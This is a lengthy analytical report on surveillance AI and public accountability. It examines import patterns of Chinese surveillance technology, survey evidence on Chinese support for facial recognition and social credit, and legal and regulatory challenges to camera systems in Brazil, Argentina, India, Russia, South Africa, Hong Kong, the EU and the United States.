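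Their other measure, the quality of elections, captures even less of public accountability. Across countries, its correlation with the Polity score is only 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If two measures of democracy agree this little, neither is likely to show whether the cleaner at the station could get an explanation from the police. Researchers would do better to record whether each country has a regulator that can inspect police systems, whether its parliament sees the contracts, and whether a court has ever ordered a system to stop. They could then check whether purchases fall when one of these powers comes into force.

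### Price, crime, cities and loans

Governments could have other reasons to buy surveillance AI, and some are more common in countries with weak accountability. These countries are often poorer, for example, so they may choose Chinese equipment because it is cheap. Beraja and colleagues mention price as a possible explanation but do not test it. The median deal was worth $22.5 million for Chinese vendors and $21.5 million for others, which seems to count against the price explanation. But they knew the value of only about 5% of the deals. They also did not know what each deal included, and a Chinese vendor might supply twice as many cameras for the same money.

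A lack of domestic suppliers could also matter. The researchers found that countries without their own AI investment imported more surveillance AI from China. This would help explain why a government buys abroad, but not why it buys more after unrest.

Crime is a more serious alternative explanation, because the trade study defines unrest very broadly. The definition includes protests and demands, but also assaults, fights, mass violence, investigations and expressions of disapproval. A government that buys cameras after a massacre would look the same in the data as one that buys them after a peaceful march. The researchers could separate the two by repeating the analysis for protests alone. They did this in their study of China and found that protests alone also led the police to buy more facial recognition. In the rest of the world, some of the purchases may have been a response to violence.

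Urban growth could also increase demand, since growing cities need to manage traffic and emergency calls, which safe city systems are meant to help with. However, cities grow gradually, and the link between unrest and imports held up when the researchers allowed for each country's own trend over time. Growth might explain why a country bought a system at all, but probably not why it bought one in a year of protests.

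Beraja and colleagues also compared regime type with 167 other characteristics of importing countries, such as the size of the labour force and energy production. Regime type was among those with the strongest links to imports of Chinese surveillance AI. But they tested each characteristic separately, so the results can't show how much regime type matters among countries that are equally poor, urban and violent.

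Of the possible explanations, Chinese loans have the most evidence from individual countries. Feldstein says Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan might not have had access to the technology without such loans, and African governments often borrow from Chinese state banks to pay for city surveillance. But across all importers, Beraja and colleagues found no clear evidence that countries receiving more Chinese aid bought more surveillance AI. Chinese investment in infrastructure and construction did not rise in years of unrest either.

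These results make it unlikely that China's overall aid explains the whole pattern. They are weaker evidence about loans tied to a particular system, because a country can receive little aid overall and still get a loan for its cameras. When the researchers counted only direct finance, they found a weak link with imports, and the estimated effect of regime type fell slightly, from 22 to about 20 points. Some governments may well have wanted these systems for political reasons and been able to afford them because of the finance.

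### The World Bank's assessment

The World Bank's World Development Report 2026, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, presents these findings with more confidence than the research supports. It says that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance technologies, especially after unrest, and that the technologies suppress later unrest. Its only source for this is *AI-tocracy*, which is about purchases within China. The finding on imports comes from the trade study and has the limits described above. The finding on suppression comes from Chinese prefectures, whose police have plenty of cameras, large databases and skilled staff. The same software might do much less for a police force with none of these.

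The World Bank argues that surveillance AI could shift power further towards the state in the many low- and middle-income countries with weak courts and few limits on executive power, and that little would prevent its misuse. But it adds that AI can also help citizens monitor their government. In Ukraine, Transparency International's DOZORRO project uses machine learning to flag suspicious public contracts and passes complaints to regulators and the police. It has reviewed thousands of risky tenders since 2017. The project is possible because Ukraine publishes its procurement data, which many of the governments that buy safe city systems don't do.

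The bank calls the extent of the chilling effect in low- and middle-income countries "an empirical question that warrants further research". The Chinese results don't measure this effect, because a count of protests doesn't show why fewer people protested. People may have been afraid that a camera would identify them, the police may have detained the organisers, or officials may have dealt with people's complaints.

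## Does a lack of protest mean that people accept surveillance?

People who don't protest against surveillance may approve of it, but they may also know little about it or be afraid to object. To tell these reasons apart, researchers have asked people their opinions, tested whether new information changes them, and looked for ways to let people answer without putting themselves at risk.

### Culture or politics?

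Some researchers who study emotional AI, another name for emotion detection, argue that facial recognition meets less resistance in China than in Western countries because Chinese people value collective security more than individual privacy. If that is right, the lack of protest reflects what people want, and outsiders who call for stricter limits are pushing their own values.

The political explanation is that people in China may care about privacy as much as anyone else, but they seldom learn how the police use these systems, or they think it is dangerous to complain. MERICS's *What do young Chinese think about social credit* (2020) notes that Western commentators often assume Chinese people care less about privacy, although it is hard to learn objectively what Chinese people think.

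The two explanations lead to different predictions. If culture is the main reason, telling people about repression should matter less in China than elsewhere, and people should give similar answers whether or not they are anonymous. If the reason is political, information and anonymity should both make a difference.

People may also not protest because cameras, which they may never notice, bother them less than a neighbour who informs on them. *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* (Xu, 2023) argues that digital surveillance offends people less than in-person surveillance because no person intrudes on their private lives. In an experiment with Chinese students, Xu also found that it was less likely to damage trust between people.

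### Opinion in four countries

Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021) surveyed 6,633 people in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States in August and September 2019 for *Between security and convenience*. They recruited participants through more than 100 apps and websites, with quotas for age, gender and region. The table covers the 6,099 participants who had heard of facial recognition.

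| | Accept it in general | Oppose it in general | Accept government use | Accept central government running it | Accept private companies running it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 67% | 9% | 51% | 60% | 17% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 22% | 42% | 47% | 20% |
| United States | 48% | 25% | 37% | 35% | 30% |
| Germany | 38% | 31% | 38% | 37% | 15% |

Acceptance of facial recognition in China was 17 to 29 points higher than in the other countries on the general question, but only 9 to 14 points higher on government use. If a preference for collective security explained the difference, the gap should be widest when the government uses the technology. Answers to the general question probably also reflect attitudes to facial recognition on phones, since more than 78% of the Chinese respondents had come across it on a smartphone. However, Chinese respondents were the most willing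 to let the central government run the technology, which fits the cultural explanation somewhat better.

Other surveys that Kostka and colleagues cite make it harder to argue that opinion in China and the West is sharply divided. In the World Values Survey, 43% of people in China said their government should "definitely" have the right to keep public areas under video surveillance, compared with 35% in the United Kingdom, 26% in Germany and 23% in the United States. The British figure was closer to China's than to the American one. In another survey, of 6,100 people in China, 75% wanted the option of using traditional identification instead of facial recognition.

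The four-country survey has some weaknesses. It covers only internet users, who received small rewards for answering. A fifth of the German respondents said they had seen facial recognition in streets and railway stations, although it had been tried at only one Berlin station, so some were probably thinking of ordinary cameras. Kostka and colleagues also acknowledge that some Chinese respondents may have hidden their objections.

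A later survey shows that people in China support some kinds of surveillance more than others. For *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) asked 2,133 internet users, most of them young, to rate four measures from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 4 ("strongly support") in March and April 2023. Cameras in public places averaged about 3.35 and cameras in residential compounds about 3.3. Tracking people's location through their phones averaged about 2.7, and analysing their messages, searches and purchases about 2.2, which means respondents leaned towards opposing it. People who worried more about privacy were no less supportive of cameras, but they were less supportive of phone monitoring. They apparently didn't think street cameras threatened their privacy much.

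### What people think once they know more

China's social credit system is a set of national and local schemes that reward people for conduct officials consider trustworthy and penalise them for the opposite. Someone on a blacklist may be unable to take certain trains or get a loan. At least ten local governments have added penalties for petitioners and protesters. Even so, almost 80% of respondents in opinion surveys support the system.

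In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), Xu, Kostka and Cao suspected that many supporters of these systems didn't know they were used for repression. In 2019 they randomly divided 750 students at three universities into four groups. One group read about the system punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident, another read about it punishing a citizen who had criticised the government, a third read about both, and a control group read about neither.

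The students' average support for China's social credit system was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about the repression lowered it by 12%, or about 0.9 points, according to *Information Control and Public Support for China’s Social Credit System*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. The story about the drunk driver did not raise support, perhaps because the students had already heard that side.

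The researchers also read 646 reports on social credit from China's three most important state media outlets. Only about 18 (2.8%) were negative, and just one had a sentence about possible political repression. A few lines in the questionnaire gave students information that these outlets had almost entirely left out. The effect was larger among students who relied only on state media, as one would expect if press control had kept this information from them.

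This is good evidence that press scrutiny could change opinion, though it doesn't show by how much. A newspaper could cover the subject every week, but its readers could ignore it, and the government could reply. The students attended elite universities, and other people might react differently. In a separate national survey of 2,028 internet users, those who had learned about the system from state media supported it more, but this may be because people who already trust the government prefer state media.

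Chen and Zhan ran a similar experiment in their 2023 survey. Everyone read about the benefits of surveillance, such as catching criminals. Some also read that the state could analyse their daily activities, that it had used surveillance to suppress dissent, or both. In one example, the state had used pandemic health codes, which controlled where people could go, to stop bank customers from withdrawing their money. Reading both kinds of information lowered support for public cameras by 4% and for the two kinds of phone monitoring by about 12%. The examples came from Chinese state media, so people apparently don't always think of the facts available to them when they judge surveillance.

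Information about surveillance has to seem relevant to people to affect their support for it. Xu, Krueger and colleagues showed 1,600 people in China either a Western or a Chinese account of the social credit system. The Western account was associated with lower support only among people who were also told that the system monitored social behaviour. It made no difference among those told that the system monitored finances.

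The cultural explanation is the weakest when countries are compared. *Authoritarian surveillance and public support for digital governance solutions* (Karpa and Rochlitz, 2024) reports experiments in Russia, Turkey, Germany, the United States and Estonia. In all five countries, learning that the government might misuse digital tools reduced people's support for them, as it had in China. Culture may still affect how much support people start with, but Chinese respondents are not unusual in caring about misuse.

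Information can also affect what people are willing to do. In *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, Fisman, Li and Miao (2025) showed people in China short videos about a proposed public security law. Critical videos raised the share willing to send the government an objection by 6.6 percentage points, from a base of about 11%. Nationalist videos lowered it by 4.8 points. A government that controls which videos people see can therefore influence how many objections it receives.

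### Answers nobody can trace

Some people may know about the repression and still tell a pollster that they approve. In *Knowing Is Disturbing* (2023), Guo and Kostka gave 4,507 people in China different versions of a story. In some, a character discovers that the authorities are recording his or her payments, journeys and chats. Readers of those versions became much more negative about surveillance in the story, but their views of the government's actual policies worsened less than half as much. These readers may have been hiding their real views or have found ways to justify a system they have to live with.

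A list experiment lets people express a risky opinion without admitting to it. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups and ask each person how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. For example, the first group gets three harmless statements and agrees with 1.4 on average. The second group gets the same three plus "I support police use of facial recognition" and agrees with 1.9. Because chance alone decided who got which list, the extra statement must account for the difference:

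1.9 − 1.4 = 0.5

So about 50% of people support it. If 80% had said so when asked directly, about 30 percentage points of that support would seem to be false. The method does not hide the views of someone who agrees with all four statements or with none, so researchers choose harmless statements that few people would accept or reject as a set.

In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick used this method in two online surveys in 2020, each with about 2,000 people. When asked directly, about 94% of respondents said they supported Xi Jinping, China's leader, but the list experiments put his support at 65% to 70%. Agreement that China's system of government is the best was between 85% and 89% when people were asked directly, and just over 50% in the list experiments. Across all the questions on support, the average gap between the two methods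 was more than 25 percentage points.

In the first survey, 64% of respondents said directly that they would not protest against the government, and only 8% of those, or about 5% of all respondents, gave fear as the reason. In the list experiments, nearly 40% of all respondents agreed that they would not protest because they feared the consequences. Part of the difference may come from the wording, because people answering the direct question had to choose between fear and support for the government's policies.

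However, list experiments can make people look less supportive than they are. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) tested the method by asking Russians about Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, whom they had no obvious reason to lie about. In 2021, 56% said directly that they supported Castro, but the list experiment put support at 34%. People seem to undercount when a list gets longer. The shortfall for Castro ranged from 9 points in 2015 to 31 points in one version in 2022. If Chinese respondents undercounted by 9 points, most of the gap that Carter and colleagues found would remain, but if they undercounted by 31, none of it would.

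Undercounting would make fear look rarer, so it can't explain the result on fear. Careless answers could explain it, because they pull every estimate towards 50%. Someone who picks a number at random will pick one that is half a point higher, on average, when the list grows from three statements to four. But Carter and colleagues got much the same results when they left out inattentive respondents.

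Carter and colleagues review earlier list experiments in China, which had conflicting results. One found no concealment, and another found that people overstated their trust in government by 5 to 14 points. A third also found concealment, but its respondents were younger, richer and better educated than the population. In *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, Truex (2025) judges that stated support for the government is extremely high but probably exaggerated. The evidence doesn't support a much more precise conclusion. Carter and colleagues asked about the Communist Party's rule, not about cameras, so we still don't know how many people hide their opinion of facial recognition.

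### Evidence of a chilling effect

Interviews provide the most direct accounts of people holding back from protest. Wakabi told CIVICUS that activists and journalists in African countries with smart city systems are less willing to attend protests because they fear the police will identify and arrest them later. Civil society groups also report more anxiety about the risks to their members. This is an expert's summary without numbers, and it concerns the people with the most reason to worry. Guo and Kostka interviewed 64 people in ten Chinese cities and heard a wider range of views. One interviewee said that only criminals would mind cameras, while another was disgusted that the messaging app WeChat monitored private conversations.

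Surveys can reach more people, but they only record what people say they would do. The 40% in the list experiment who feared the consequences of protesting could have been afraid of being reported by an informer or losing their jobs, as well as being identified by facial recognition. Guo and Kostka cite several studies in which fear of digital surveillance or censorship discouraged people from taking part in politics. But surveillance and censorship deter people only if they expect to be punished. Otherwise, they may get angry and look for a way around the controls.

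Evidence about behaviour would be the most convincing, but it is mostly indirect. Carter and colleagues cite research by Lauren Young in Zimbabwe showing that even mild fear makes people less willing to dissent, which supports one step in the argument that surveillance deters protest through fear. The fall in protests where Chinese police had more facial recognition could have other causes. Behaviour can also change in the other direction. Guo and Kostka describe research in which abruptly blocking websites led people with no political aims to learn how to get round the block, simply because they wanted to keep using the sites.

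A chilling effect seems likely among activists who have seen others arrested. The evidence for a chilling effect in the general population is much weaker, since many people barely notice the cameras.

### When does support count as consent?

Much of the support is probably real. Students who had just read about the repression of a government critic still rated social credit about 6.6 out of 10. In Chen and Zhan's survey, public cameras remained popular even among people who had read about both monitoring and repression. Some people also have an understandable reason to support social credit. Those who trust others least tend to like it more, because they hope it will make people behave honestly in a country where safety scandals and broken contracts are common.

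Consent requires people to know what they are agreeing to and to be able to refuse. Someone who has heard only that surveillance is used to catch drunk drivers has not agreed to its use to punish critics. Refusing also seems to make little difference. Most of the people Chen and Zhan surveyed opposed the analysis of their phone use, yet the state can already obtain such data. Police officers in one southern city told the researchers that they needed only city-level permission to get location data, and that this data had become their preferred surveillance tool.

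A poll is better evidence of consent where newspapers can report abuses, people can answer safely, and a majority against a system could get it removed. The British and German figures are therefore better evidence than the Chinese ones, but even in Britain and Germany, a majority can't consent on behalf of the people the police stop most often.

In China, those people may also be the least free to answer honestly. When Carter and colleagues asked directly, members of ethnic minorities were more likely than Han Chinese to say they supported Xi. In the list experiments, their support was about 20 points lower than Han support. A poll that asks directly about facial recognition could similarly miscount Uyghurs as some of the technology's strongest supporters.

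## Where have courts, regulators and journalists changed a system?

People who object to a surveillance system can do little about it unless someone has the power to change it and the operator obeys. Courts, regulators, city councils and voters have sometimes had that power. Journalists don't, but they can supply the evidence. How much any of them achieves also depends on what they can find out.

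### Advertising screens in the São Paulo metro

In 2018 ViaQuatro, a private company that runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, installed advertising screens with cameras at seven stations. The software came from an American company, AdMobilize, according to Biometric Update's *Metro facial biometrics, emotion, gender detection system legitimacy disputed in Brazil court*. The software estimated passengers' age, gender and emotions and measured how long an advert held their attention. ViaQuatro did not tell passengers about any of this.

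Idec, a Brazilian consumer group, sued on 30 August 2018, according to Alana (2020), a children's rights organisation that later advised the court. It used a public civil action, which lets an association sue on behalf of everyone affected, so no passenger had to prove that a camera had filmed them. Idec wanted the cameras switched off and at least R$100 million in damages.

Public prosecutors at the Ministério Público (2018) supported an immediate order to stop. They relied on an email from ViaQuatro, the company's press releases and news photographs of the screens. They did not need a leak because ViaQuatro had publicised the product, which earned it advertising money, whereas a police force has less reason to publicise its cameras.

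The court gave ViaQuatro 48 hours to switch off the cameras and set a fine of R$50,000 for each day of delay. After Idec asked for further measures, the court also ordered the company to cover the lenses with stickers. ViaQuatro reported that it had complied.

At the full hearing, ViaQuatro argued that its software detected faces without recognising anyone and kept only statistics. São Paulo's 37th Civil Court (2021) ruled that the company had to prove this, because it ran a public service and admitted capturing passengers' faces. ViaQuatro never asked for an expert to examine the working system, and instead offered an expert report from a separate lawsuit that three individuals had brought against it and lost. The judge, Patrícia Martins Conceição, refused the report because Idec had had no chance to question the expert. She added that the expert had tested identical equipment rather than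 the cameras in the stations.

The prosecutors pointed out that the three individuals had faced the company alone, with less money and technical knowledge. Idec had the support of prosecutors and public defenders, and it filed its own technical opinion. The two lawsuits were not identical, but they suggest that a right to sue helps an organisation much more than it helps a single passenger.

ViaQuatro would have lost even if its account of the software had been true. Brazil's data protection law requires specific consent for the use of biometric data in a case like this, and the judge thought merely detecting a face probably counted as using such data. China's 2025 measures, by contrast, seem not to cover cameras that read mood without identifying anyone. The judge also found that ViaQuatro had broken consumer law by telling passengers nothing, and had violated their right to control the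 use of their image. Some of those passengers were children, who have extra legal protection.

The digital rights group Access Now filed an expert opinion with the court on the lack of scientific basis for emotion detection, according to its report *Data for sale in Brazil* (2020). The judge decided the case without ruling on that question, so ViaQuatro could not get round the judgment by buying more accurate software.

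The judgment gives much less protection to people whom the police are watching. The judge contrasted the advertising cameras with security cameras, which she considered necessary for passengers' safety. However, in March 2022 another São Paulo court ordered the state-owned Metro company to switch off, at least temporarily, a much larger facial recognition system it had used since early 2020, and the court rejected the company's appeal the next month, according to Global Voices' *Brazilian facial recognition ruling can set an important precedent for country-wide use* (2022).

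ViaQuatro may bring its system back if it gives passengers clear information and gets their consent first. The judge set damages at R$100,000, a thousandth of what Idec had asked for. She noted that nobody had proved the company shared the images or stored them permanently, and she worried that a huge award might harm the service or raise fares. In May 2023 an appeal court increased the damages to R$500,000, payable to a public fund, according to Idec (2023). ViaQuatro could still appeal at that point.

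According to Access Now's *Privacy win for 350,000 people in São Paulo*, the ruling protects 350,000 people, so the final award works out at about R$1.40 each. The daily fine was a much greater threat, because ten days of disobedience would have cost as much as the final award. The early order came more than four years before the appeal ruling, and without it the cameras could have kept running through most of the case.

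### Seven million requests in Buenos Aires

In 2019 the city of Buenos Aires connected facial recognition to cameras in streets and metro stations to search for people on a national list of fugitives. That year police held a man named Guillermo Ibarrola for six days over a robbery he had nothing to do with. The software had recognised him correctly, but the list contained his identity number instead of that of another man with a similar name, so more accurate software would not have prevented his arrest.

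The Argentine digital rights organisation ODIA and human rights organisation CELS challenged the system in the city's courts. Judge Roberto Gallardo obtained official records and compared them with the watchlist. The list had about 40,000 names, but the city had asked the national identity register for biometric data on more than 7 million people, including leading politicians and activists. City officials denied spying on anyone. Gallardo suspended the system in April 2022.

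The judge could discover those requests because he could demand records from both the city and the national government. Watching the cameras or reading the contract would not have revealed them to an outsider.

A second judge, Elena Liberatori, ruled in September 2022 that the city had introduced the system unlawfully, without the oversight its own law required. An appeal court upheld her decision in April 2023 but allowed the city to restart the system once it met conditions including working oversight and an assessment of the effects on people's rights. By 2024 the city government was pressing to bring the system back. The lawsuit won a suspension, but how much it protects people in the long run depends on how strictly someone checks those conditions.

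### Hyderabad and Moscow

S.Q. Masood, an activist in Hyderabad, the capital of the Indian state of Telangana, was riding home during a Covid lockdown in May 2021 when police stopped him. They told him to take off his mask and photographed him. He wrote to the police to ask why and got no answer, so he petitioned the Telangana High Court with the help of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian campaign group. He argued that no law authorised the state's use of facial recognition and that it violated the constitutional right to privacy.

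In January 2022, the court agreed to hear the case and asked the government to respond. Two years later it had still not ruled. Masood had a right to sue, a capable organisation behind him and judges who could have ruled against the police. But the court issued no early order like the one in São Paulo, so the police could keep using the software while the case continued.

Nikolay Glukhin won his case against Russia, but the ruling had little practical effect. In August 2019 he travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram, identified him, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration.

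In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used facial recognition to find Glukhin, although he could not prove it because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The court relied on how quickly the police had found him and on the government's failure to offer another explanation. As in São Paulo, the judges did not let an operator benefit from the absence of evidence that only it could have supplied. They ruled that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages.

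By then, though, Russia had been out of the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the court, for more than a year. A 2022 Russian law also bars the authorities from carrying out any of the court's judgments that became final after 15 March 2022. The judgment may be more useful elsewhere, since protesters in the Council's 46 member states can cite it against their own police.

### An objection before the purchase

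South Africa's data regulator spoke up before the police had bought any cameras. On 7 September 2026 the State Information Technology Agency invited bids to supply the national police with body and dashboard cameras for three years, at an estimated R45 million (tender listing, Vuza, 2026). The agency said the cameras would secure evidence for court and send live video so that the police could dispatch help (Guest, 2026, *Top ICT tenders*).

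The tender documents also asked for facial recognition, although no law governed its use and the agency had not set the number of cameras, according to *SAPS wants to deploy AI bodycams with facial recognition* (van Rooyen, 2026). The public often sees body cameras as a way to monitor police, but adding facial recognition would also let officers use them to monitor the public.

Within about a week of the South African police tender for body cameras, the Information Regulator said that the country's privacy law prohibits such facial recognition by default (van Rooyen, 2026, *Saps bodycam tender collides with Popia's biometrics rules*). But the law exempts bodies that enforce criminal law from the ban on processing biometric data, so the police could claim the exemption and a court might have to decide how far it goes. The regulator has confronted the police before, and its *Enforcement Notices*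 include one addressed to the national police commissioner.

Bids were due by 29 September. It is unclear whether the agency then removed facial recognition from the specification or awarded a contract. A delay would not show that the regulator had succeeded, because the purchase has had other problems. Briefly's *SAPS Body-Worn Camera Rollout Stalled as SITA Forced to Re-advertise Bid* reports that the agency had to start again after the police failed to get an exemption from normal procurement rules, and that the acting police minister could not give parliament a date for the rollout.

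Even so, the objection was well timed. The tender was public, so a journalist could read it and the regulator could respond while a change would still have cost very little. Many African governments have avoided such scrutiny by keeping their surveillance contracts secret.

### A police inspector's approval

On 16 November 2026 Hong Kong's police switched on facial recognition across SmartView, their camera network. The software will also monitor crowds and read number plates, according to CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026). The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026) reports that the network has more than 10,000 cameras, with about 60,000 planned by 2028. The police told Zhao (2026), in *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*, that the network's purposes include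 safeguarding national security as well as fighting crime.

The main published safeguard is that an officer ranked inspector or above must authorise the use of facial recognition, according to The Star's *Hong Kong police to enable AI facial recognition on CCTV network* (2026). This could prevent some abuse, such as a constable looking up a former partner. But an inspector belongs to the same force as the officer requesting the search, and inspector is one of the lower officer ranks. If senior commanders wanted to identify people at a demonstration, an inspector would find it hard to refuse.

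The police also promise to have officers review every match and to keep facial recognition data for no more than 180 days. They normally delete the footage after about a month, but according to *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026), a digest of local press reports, they can still use the remaining data to find out when and where a person appeared. Someone who challenged a match three months later might find that the police still had the record of it but not the video.

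The police are also connecting cameras in shopping centres. Cheng reports in *Hong Kong aims to add facial recognition to public CCTVs this year* that their chief had earlier said facial recognition was waiting for legal and technical issues to be resolved. At a briefing on 5 November, the police said their own lawyers and the city's privacy commissioner had found the connections lawful. One officer said the commissioner saw "absolutely no problem". As of 8 November the commissioner had apparently made no public statement, so the public knew the commissioner's opinion only from the police, whom the commissioner is supposed to check. In guidance from 2025, the commissioner said that people don't normally expect cameras to identify and track them, and that using cameras this way needs strong justification.

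The same commissioner was more open about a private operator. On 13 November the office on its own initiative began a compliance check of facial recognition gates at a housing estate with more than 8,000 households, according to *Facial recognition gates at Hong Kong's Laguna City* (2026). Residents did not know whether they could keep using door cards. In mainland China, too, people have had more success against companies than against the police.

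Hong Kong's police say that by 31 October SmartView had helped them detect 2,192 criminal cases and arrest 2,831 people. These figures predate the launch of facial recognition, so they are little evidence of what it adds. During an October trial, police found a missing person in their eighties within 90 minutes of the report, which is a real benefit. Such searches could also require approval from a judge or an independent commissioner, except in emergencies.

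### A lie detector at the European border

Democracies also keep surveillance systems secret. Between 2016 and 2019 the European Union paid about €4.5 million for iBorderCtrl, a project that tested automated lie detection on travellers, with trials planned in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. An animated border guard questioned travellers through a webcam, and software scanned their faces for supposed signs of deceit.

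A journalist for The Intercept, an American news site, tested the lie-detection system at the border between Serbia and Hungary in 2019. She answered 16 questions honestly, and the system classified four of her answers as lies. It did not show her the result, so she later obtained it by requesting her data under European privacy law. One person's test can't establish an error rate, but it gave the public a concrete example of the system's errors, and the developers controlled almost all the other evidence.

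Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, asked the EU agency that funded the project for the project's documents, including the ethical and legal assessments. The agency refused much of the request to protect the developers' commercial interests, so he sued. In December 2021 the EU's General Court ordered the agency to reconsider and to release more, but let it withhold details specific to the project. The EU's highest court rejected his appeal in September 2023.

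Unlike Masood, Breyer got a ruling. The operator in his case also obeys its courts, unlike the one in Glukhin's. But the trial of iBorderCtrl had ended more than two years before the first judgment. It never became a working border system, and that can't be credited to the lawsuit. The case shows how commercial secrecy can keep the public from judging a state project even where the courts are independent.

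### American towns and their number-plate cameras

At least ten American local governments moved to restrict or drop number-plate cameras from Flock Safety between the summer and early November 2026, according to a TechCrunch report listed in Crow's Nest's *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026), a daily digest of surveillance news. Police had searched the company's database on immigration matters. Voters in League City, Texas, rejected the cameras, and the city said it would disable them. In Massachusetts, Haverhill cancelled its police contract and New Bedford decided not to renew. The council in Edgewood, Kentucky, voted unanimously to remove its four cameras.

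These decisions did not require anyone to prove the cameras were illegal. A council that pays for a service can stop paying, and residents can vote against councillors who won't. Ending the service is also fairly cheap, since a town that lets a contract expire has no foreign loan to repay. A Ugandan or Zambian city council that objected to its national government's cameras would have no contract to end and no vote on whether to keep them.

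Records of misuse have added to the pressure. In Florida, prosecutors charged one sheriff's deputy over 381 number-plate searches, many of them reportedly aimed at one woman, and later dropped the charges. Another former deputy is accused of running more than 100 searches on his wife. Nobody could have counted these searches without the systems' logs, but hundreds of improper searches suggest that nobody was reading the logs very often.

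Cameras can keep collecting data after a vote to stop them. Police in Excelsior Springs, Missouri, disclosed that cameras they had covered with bags were still capturing drivers' data. Residents who saw the bags would reasonably have assumed that the cameras were off, as São Paulo's passengers did when they saw the stickers. Confirming that cameras are off requires checking whether data is still reaching the operator.

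The scale is small so far, and Edgewood's four devices are a tiny fraction of the cameras Flock has sold. Some places are also adding other kinds of surveillance. In the same week, St. Louis police began sending drones to emergency calls, and Oakland police proposed the same.

### What the successes have in common

The table compares the cases by who acted, what they knew and how the operator responded.

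| Case | Who acted | Main evidence | Operator's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| São Paulo metro screens | Civil court | The company's publicity and admissions | Reported switching the cameras off |
| Buenos Aires | City courts | Official data requests | Suspended the system, later sought its return |
| Telangana | High Court, without a ruling by 2024 | One man's encounter with police | Continued |
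| Moscow metro | European Court of Human Rights | Speed of the arrest, no other explanation | Russia does not enforce the ruling |
| South African police | Data regulator | A public tender | Unclear |
| Hong Kong police | Nobody outside the force in public | The force's own statements | Expanded |
| iBorderCtrl | EU courts and a journalist | Her test results and some documents | Released more after the trial ended |
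| Flock cameras | Councils and voters | Search logs and press reports | Several towns ended their use |

In every successful case, disclosure came before the system changed. In São Paulo the information came from the operator's own marketing, and in Buenos Aires it came through a judge who could demand records. The courts also allowed organisations to sue on the public's behalf, which spared individuals the cost of suing and the nearly impossible task of proving what a camera had done to them.

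Independent judges were necessary in the lawsuits but not enough. Glukhin won at the European Court of Human Rights, but the ruling changed nothing for passengers in Moscow because Russia would not comply. The American towns needed no judge because the body that objected was also the customer. Whether an institution has authority over the operator seems to matter more than what kind of institution it is.

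Speed also matters, because an order at the start of a case can protect people while the lawyers argue, whereas a ruling after the trial or the arrest mostly helps people in later cases. South Africa's regulator acted earliest, but the police may find it easy to ignore an objection that isn't backed by an order.

These conditions come from very few cases, which are not a random sample. Lawyers pick claims they think they can win, campaigners publicise their victories, and nobody sues over a system they haven't discovered. Suppose 100 people challenged surveillance systems and five succeeded. If the press covered only those five and three notable defeats, a reader would see a success rate above 60% when the real rate was 5%.

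A better test would cover every complaint about police cameras that reached a court or regulator in several countries over a fixed period, including those the complainants dropped. It would include many cases like that of the three people who sued ViaQuatro on their own and lost. Their case appears in the judgment in Idec's case only because ViaQuatro tried to reuse the expert report from it.

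## Why might AI ethics written in Europe fail elsewhere?

The lawsuits in São Paulo and Buenos Aires worked because judges could demand evidence and give orders. European AI ethics largely assumes that such judges exist. Documents like the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* ask operators to respect privacy, explain their systems and keep humans in charge, and they also assume that somebody will notice if an operator doesn't.

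Critics give two reasons why European AI ethics principles might fail in Uganda or India, often without distinguishing them. One is that the principles express a single moral tradition, centred on the individual, and people elsewhere may reasonably see things differently. The other is that the principles may be sound but depend on courts, regulators and a press that are missing or controlled by the government. If the problem is values, people from other traditions should help rewrite the principles. But if the problem is institutions, the rewritten principles will fail too, because nobody can make the police follow them.

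### A person through other people

In Africa, the values argument usually starts from Ubuntu, an ethical tradition of southern Africa often summed up as "a person is a person through others". In *From Rationality to Relationality*, Mhlambi (2020) argues that AI developers have relied on a Western view in which rationality makes someone a person. In Ubuntu, relationships make someone a person, so Mhlambi treats the harms of automated decisions as violations of those relationships. In the thesis *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Abeba Birhane also puts relationships ahead of rationality and argues that ethics should start from context and history.

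The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) explains that the usual liberal model treats privacy as a personal right to control one's data, and consent as a single transaction that makes collecting it legitimate. But data about one person often affects others. An activist who lets the police copy her phone exposes everyone who has called her, without their consent. A relational ethics would be stricter here than one based on individual consent.

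Decolonial writers are more concerned with power. Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, compares the influence of Western technology companies with colonial rule, though corporate agendas drive it rather than government ones. Imported systems hold back local products and leave the continent dependent on foreign software. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, want developers to question their own assumptions as part of their technical work and to learn from people they would normally expect to teach. They also want developers to help renew "affective and political communities", which are held together by fellow feeling as well as politics.

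These writers base their arguments on institutions as well as values. Birhane, for example, objects that African countries import technology with little regulation or scrutiny. Birhane writes about Western companies, but the complaint about dependence applies equally to a police force that needs Huawei to maintain its cameras.

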